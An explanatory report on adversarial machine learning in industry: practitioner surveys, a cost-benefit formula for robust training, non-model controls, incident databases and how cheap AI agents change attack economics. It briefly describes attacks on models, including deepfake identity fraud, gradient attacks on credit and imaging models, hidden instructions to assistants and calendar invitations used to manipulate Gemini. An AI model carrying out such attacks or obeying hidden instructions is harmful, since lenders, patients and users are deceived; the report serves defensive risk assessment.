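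People who knew more about AI security did not give outsiders less access. The researchers suggest that access may depend on the product and how a company sells it. A lender with an online rate checker has to accept queries from strangers, however well its staff understand the risk.

These figures describe the access that companies knowingly allow, so someone who has stolen a password may have much more access. Healthcare accounted for 15.5% of the sample, and finance and insurance for 4.8%. The survey dates from spring and summer 2023, before home assistants based on language models became common.

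### A survey of 12 professionals

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports newer answers, but from only 12 people. The paper sometimes describes the study as interviews, though participants filled in a ten-minute online form. The researchers recruited them at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and through a university's alumni network.

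Five of the 12 said they had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. People with a background in security tended to worry more about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. The sample was small, and only one of the researchers' six such comparisons would remain statistically significant after the usual correction for multiple tests. That comparison concerned experience in privacy work, and the paper's text and table are inconsistent about its result.

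About two-thirds of the participants expected security measures to affect a model's accuracy more than its speed or overall performance. Too few people answered to show how common that view is, but the loss of accuracy is central to a dispute over whether companies need robust models at all.

### The case against robust models

A robust model still gives the right answer when an attacker alters its input within some limit. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies have no immediate need for one. They say that attacks are rare, that robust training is expensive and makes models less accurate, and that cheaper controls can deal with most of the risk.

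They express the trade-off as a formula. Let A be an ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy that robust training costs, and p the share of inputs that come from attackers. An ordinary mistake costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. The formula assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model errs on attacked inputs as often as on any others. Leaving out the cost of training, the two models do equally well when

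p × cₐ × (A − z) = (1 − p) × cₙ × z

The left side is the harm the robust model avoids by resisting attacks, and the right side is the harm it causes through extra mistakes on legitimate inputs. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this simplifies to z = A × p. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces one attack per 100 inputs, robust training is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points.

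The answer changes greatly if attacks do more damage than ordinary mistakes. The table shows the largest loss of accuracy, in percentage points, at which robust training still breaks even for the same model.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Same cost as a mistake | 10 times the cost | 100 times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.95 | 8.7 | 48 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.94 | 8.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0095 | 0.095 | 0.94 |

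Raff and colleagues accept that costs can differ this much in lending. A customer given a loan by mistake may return the money or face a court order, while a fraudster may move it abroad. The formula therefore supports their conclusion only where attacks are rare and cost the organisation fairly little.

No one has measured p for most companies. In the paper, the three researchers rated each type of attack using their own judgement, and put p at nearly zero for poisoning and for every white-box attack. Two of them worked for companies that sell security services, although this does not clearly favour either side of the argument.

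The loss of accuracy varies too. In the Lending Club tests, adversarial training barely changed how well the transformer ranked unaltered applications. Robust training can also need 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing, according to Raff and colleagues, but a small credit model needs so little that a lender might still be able to afford it. For chest X-rays, the stronger objection is that the defence barely worked against the text-guided attack, so a hospital could pay for robust training and still have a vulnerable model.

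### Cheaper controls and their limits

Raff and colleagues recommend several controls outside the model. A company can digitally sign its training examples and their labels so that later tampering can be detected. It can also restrict who may query a model, retrain it regularly so that an attack prepared against the old version stops working, and have experts check a random sample of its decisions.

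The random checks would also give a company its own estimate of p. If experts check n random decisions and find no attacks, the company can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. A lender would have to check about 3,000 applications to rule out a rate above one in 1,000, and 30,000 to rule out one above one in 10,000. The experts would also have to recognise attacks. They could ask loan applicants for payslips, but a well-made adversarial scan looks normal to a radiologist.

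Retraining is a weaker defence for simple credit models because a new version will probably still favour higher incomes and lower card balances, so exaggerating one's income will still work. Retraining is more useful against an attack that depends on an image model's exact weights.

The researchers also argue that white-box attackers usually have easier options. In their example, someone alters a medical image to change a diagnosis when altering the patient's record would take less effort. This is convincing for an intruder in a hospital network, but less so for the dishonest dermatologist Finlayson and colleagues imagined, who takes the photograph and sends it to the insurer without breaking in anywhere. The insurer's model makes the decision, so changing the record might achieve nothing.

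Raff and colleagues put the success rate at 33% or less when the attacker knows only part of how a model works, compared with 100% for white-box attacks, citing an experiment from an earlier paper that Raff co-wrote. In the 2018 medical tests, attacks prepared on a second model of the same design succeeded much more often. A maker that starts from a well-known public network may therefore be at greater risk than the 33% figure suggests.

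The paper argues that most organisations can do without robust models, with exceptions for governments, banks and other financial institutions, and companies whose models many customers build on. The argument therefore does not cover lenders, and may not cover some makers of medical software, such as a company that sells one diagnostic model to hundreds of hospitals. It mainly concerns evasion, poisoning and attempts to copy a model or its data, so it gives little guidance on hidden instructions to a voice assistant.

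### Attackers who do not compute gradients

Apruzzese and colleagues make a related claim in the title of their 2023 paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. Grosse and colleagues cite it to support the point that attacks in practice do not yet need to be as complex as academic methods.

The known cases mostly fit this. The fraudsters who got pandemic loans used forged tax forms, and the job seekers in the 2022 survey simply kept trying. Raff and colleagues describe a fraud against a Chinese government tax office, which used face recognition to approve invoices. The attackers stole people's photographs, animated them with deepfake software to pass the identity check, and took $77 million. They needed good software but didn't need to know the model's weights.

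This evidence is biased towards crude attacks, because a forged tax form is easier to recognise as an attack than a loan application adjusted with a gradient. Crude methods worked in the known cases, but attackers may also be using better ones without being detected.

It is also unclear how often companies would notice an attack on their models. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that most security engineers they interviewed could not detect or respond to one. In the 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners to rate how likely they were to notice an attack, from 1 to 100. The answers centred on 50 and spread evenly to either side, and the researchers judged them too uninformative to use.

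The claim still helps a company decide what to do first. For a lender, checking applicants' incomes is a higher priority than training its model against gradient attacks.

### How AI agents change the cost

An attacker has a financial reason to act when the chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds the cost. Suppose each attempt to alter a loan application needs $5,000 of expert time, and one attempt in ten succeeds. The attack is profitable only if a success brings in more than $50,000, over three times the average Lending Club loan. If an AI agent does the same work for $50, any success worth more than $500 is enough. So p in the break-even formula could rise quickly after costs fall, while the company still relied on an old estimate.

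Some evidence suggests that the technical work of attacking a model has become cheap. In Eniolade's audit of clinical models, AI agents carried out attacks such as FGSM for less than a dollar per run, but the agents had the model file and full instructions. Without the model, an agent would have to train a substitute or send many queries, which a lender may notice if they arrive as hundreds of odd applications.

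Agents could also make crude attacks cheaper. An agent could produce a different set of bank statements for each invented borrower, or reword a hidden instruction until an assistant follows it. If the cost of crude attacks falls faster than that of gradient attacks, criminals will have even less reason to use gradients, and making models robust will remain a lower priority than checking identities and limiting what an assistant can do.

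Raff and colleagues expect that if companies keep improving only their ordinary security, attacking models will eventually become the easiest route for attackers. They therefore advise companies to plan for robust models in the long term. Whether that shift happens depends on how quickly ordinary break-ins get harder, and agents may make those easier as well.

Grosse and colleagues mention a survey of 22 organisations, led by the same Mirsky who worked on forged CT scans, that predicted attackers would start using AI within 12 months. Their own respondents' answers did not support this prediction, but those answers date from before AI agents could write and run programs reliably, so they are weak evidence about the risk in 2026.

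### How an incident gets into a database

A reliable record of attacks would best reduce this uncertainty. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) propose a standard form for reporting attacks. An updated version of the paper also compares nine existing databases as of July 2026.

| Database | Entries | Where entries come from |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | over 16,600 | Media and research papers |
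| Huntr | over 2,300 | Registered users |
| AI Risk Database | over 2,000 | Registered users |
| AI Vulnerability Database | over 1,500 | Media and research papers |
| AI Incident Database | over 1,500 | Media and research papers |
| Political Deepfakes Incidents Database | 200 | Media |
| Language Model Vulnerabilities and Exposures | 136 | Media, research papers and users |
| A collection by Grosse and others | 32 | Anonymous reports |
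| MITRE ATLAS case studies | 31 | Media and research papers |

The totals are much higher than the number of attacks, because several of the databases also record unethical uses of AI and accidental harm, such as discrimination by a credit model that nobody tampered with. Others list software weaknesses that attackers may never have exploited.

Bieringer and colleagues distinguish AI security incidents from vulnerabilities. In their definition, an incident must affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and lead to actual harm, for example to people's health, rights or property. A vulnerability is a weakness that could lead to such an incident, and the same weakness can lead to many. They also recommend recording whether the attacker in an incident meant to do harm.

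Their form asks which model was involved, where its data, code and weights came from, what access the attacker had and which protections failed. These details would help someone find and warn hospitals that had bought products built on the same faulty network. When three of the researchers filled in the form for five known incidents, on average 71% of all the labels they used for an incident matched. They disagreed most about what harm had occurred.

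ETSI, a European standards body, has chosen the form as the basis for a standard. Some of the experts who reviewed it found it bureaucratic, and said that the person reporting might not have some of the information requested, or that the company might not want to share it. Reports can be anonymous, which should make companies less reluctant to share.

### What the databases miss

Most of the databases depend on public sources, mainly the media, and few take reports from the organisations involved, so an attack usually has to become public before it is recorded. If companies noticed one attack in three, recognised one in three of those as deliberate, and let one in ten of those become public, the databases would contain about one attack in 90. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

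There is some direct evidence of under-reporting. The attacks in the 2022 survey had not appeared in the press, and the anonymous collection contains about as many entries as MITRE's case studies. But the collection also includes incidents other than attacks, so the two counts are not directly comparable. Grosse and Bieringer worked on both practitioner surveys and the reporting form, so these sources are not fully independent.

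New laws will require more reports. EU makers of connected products, for example, have had to file them since September 2026. Bieringer and colleagues expect mandatory reporting to reduce dependence on the media, but it will help the public only if authorities publish the reports they receive.

### Lending, imaging and voice in the records

The comparison of databases gives no totals by sector. Raff and colleagues give a partial view, having looked for real attacks among MITRE's case studies and well-known papers. Eight cases remained after they excluded those that lacked details or were carried out entirely by hand. None involved a loan or a medical scan. The Chinese tax fraud is the closest to lending, since online lenders use similar identity checks. The one voice case was an academic attack on speaker-recognition software, and it seemed to need a room of known size and a set distance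 from the microphone.

The definitions also affect what a search would find. If someone invents a borrower and the AI system scores the false data correctly, the fraud has not clearly changed how the system works, so a database might leave the case out as ordinary fraud. Such cases are more likely to appear in court records. The researchers who used calendar invitations to open windows through Gemini attacked their own accounts, so they caused no harm and the case would count as a vulnerability.

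Someone who suspects that an altered scan misled a medical imaging model could report it to the FDA as a device problem. To show that it was an attack, the hospital would need to have kept the original scan and compared it with the file the model received.
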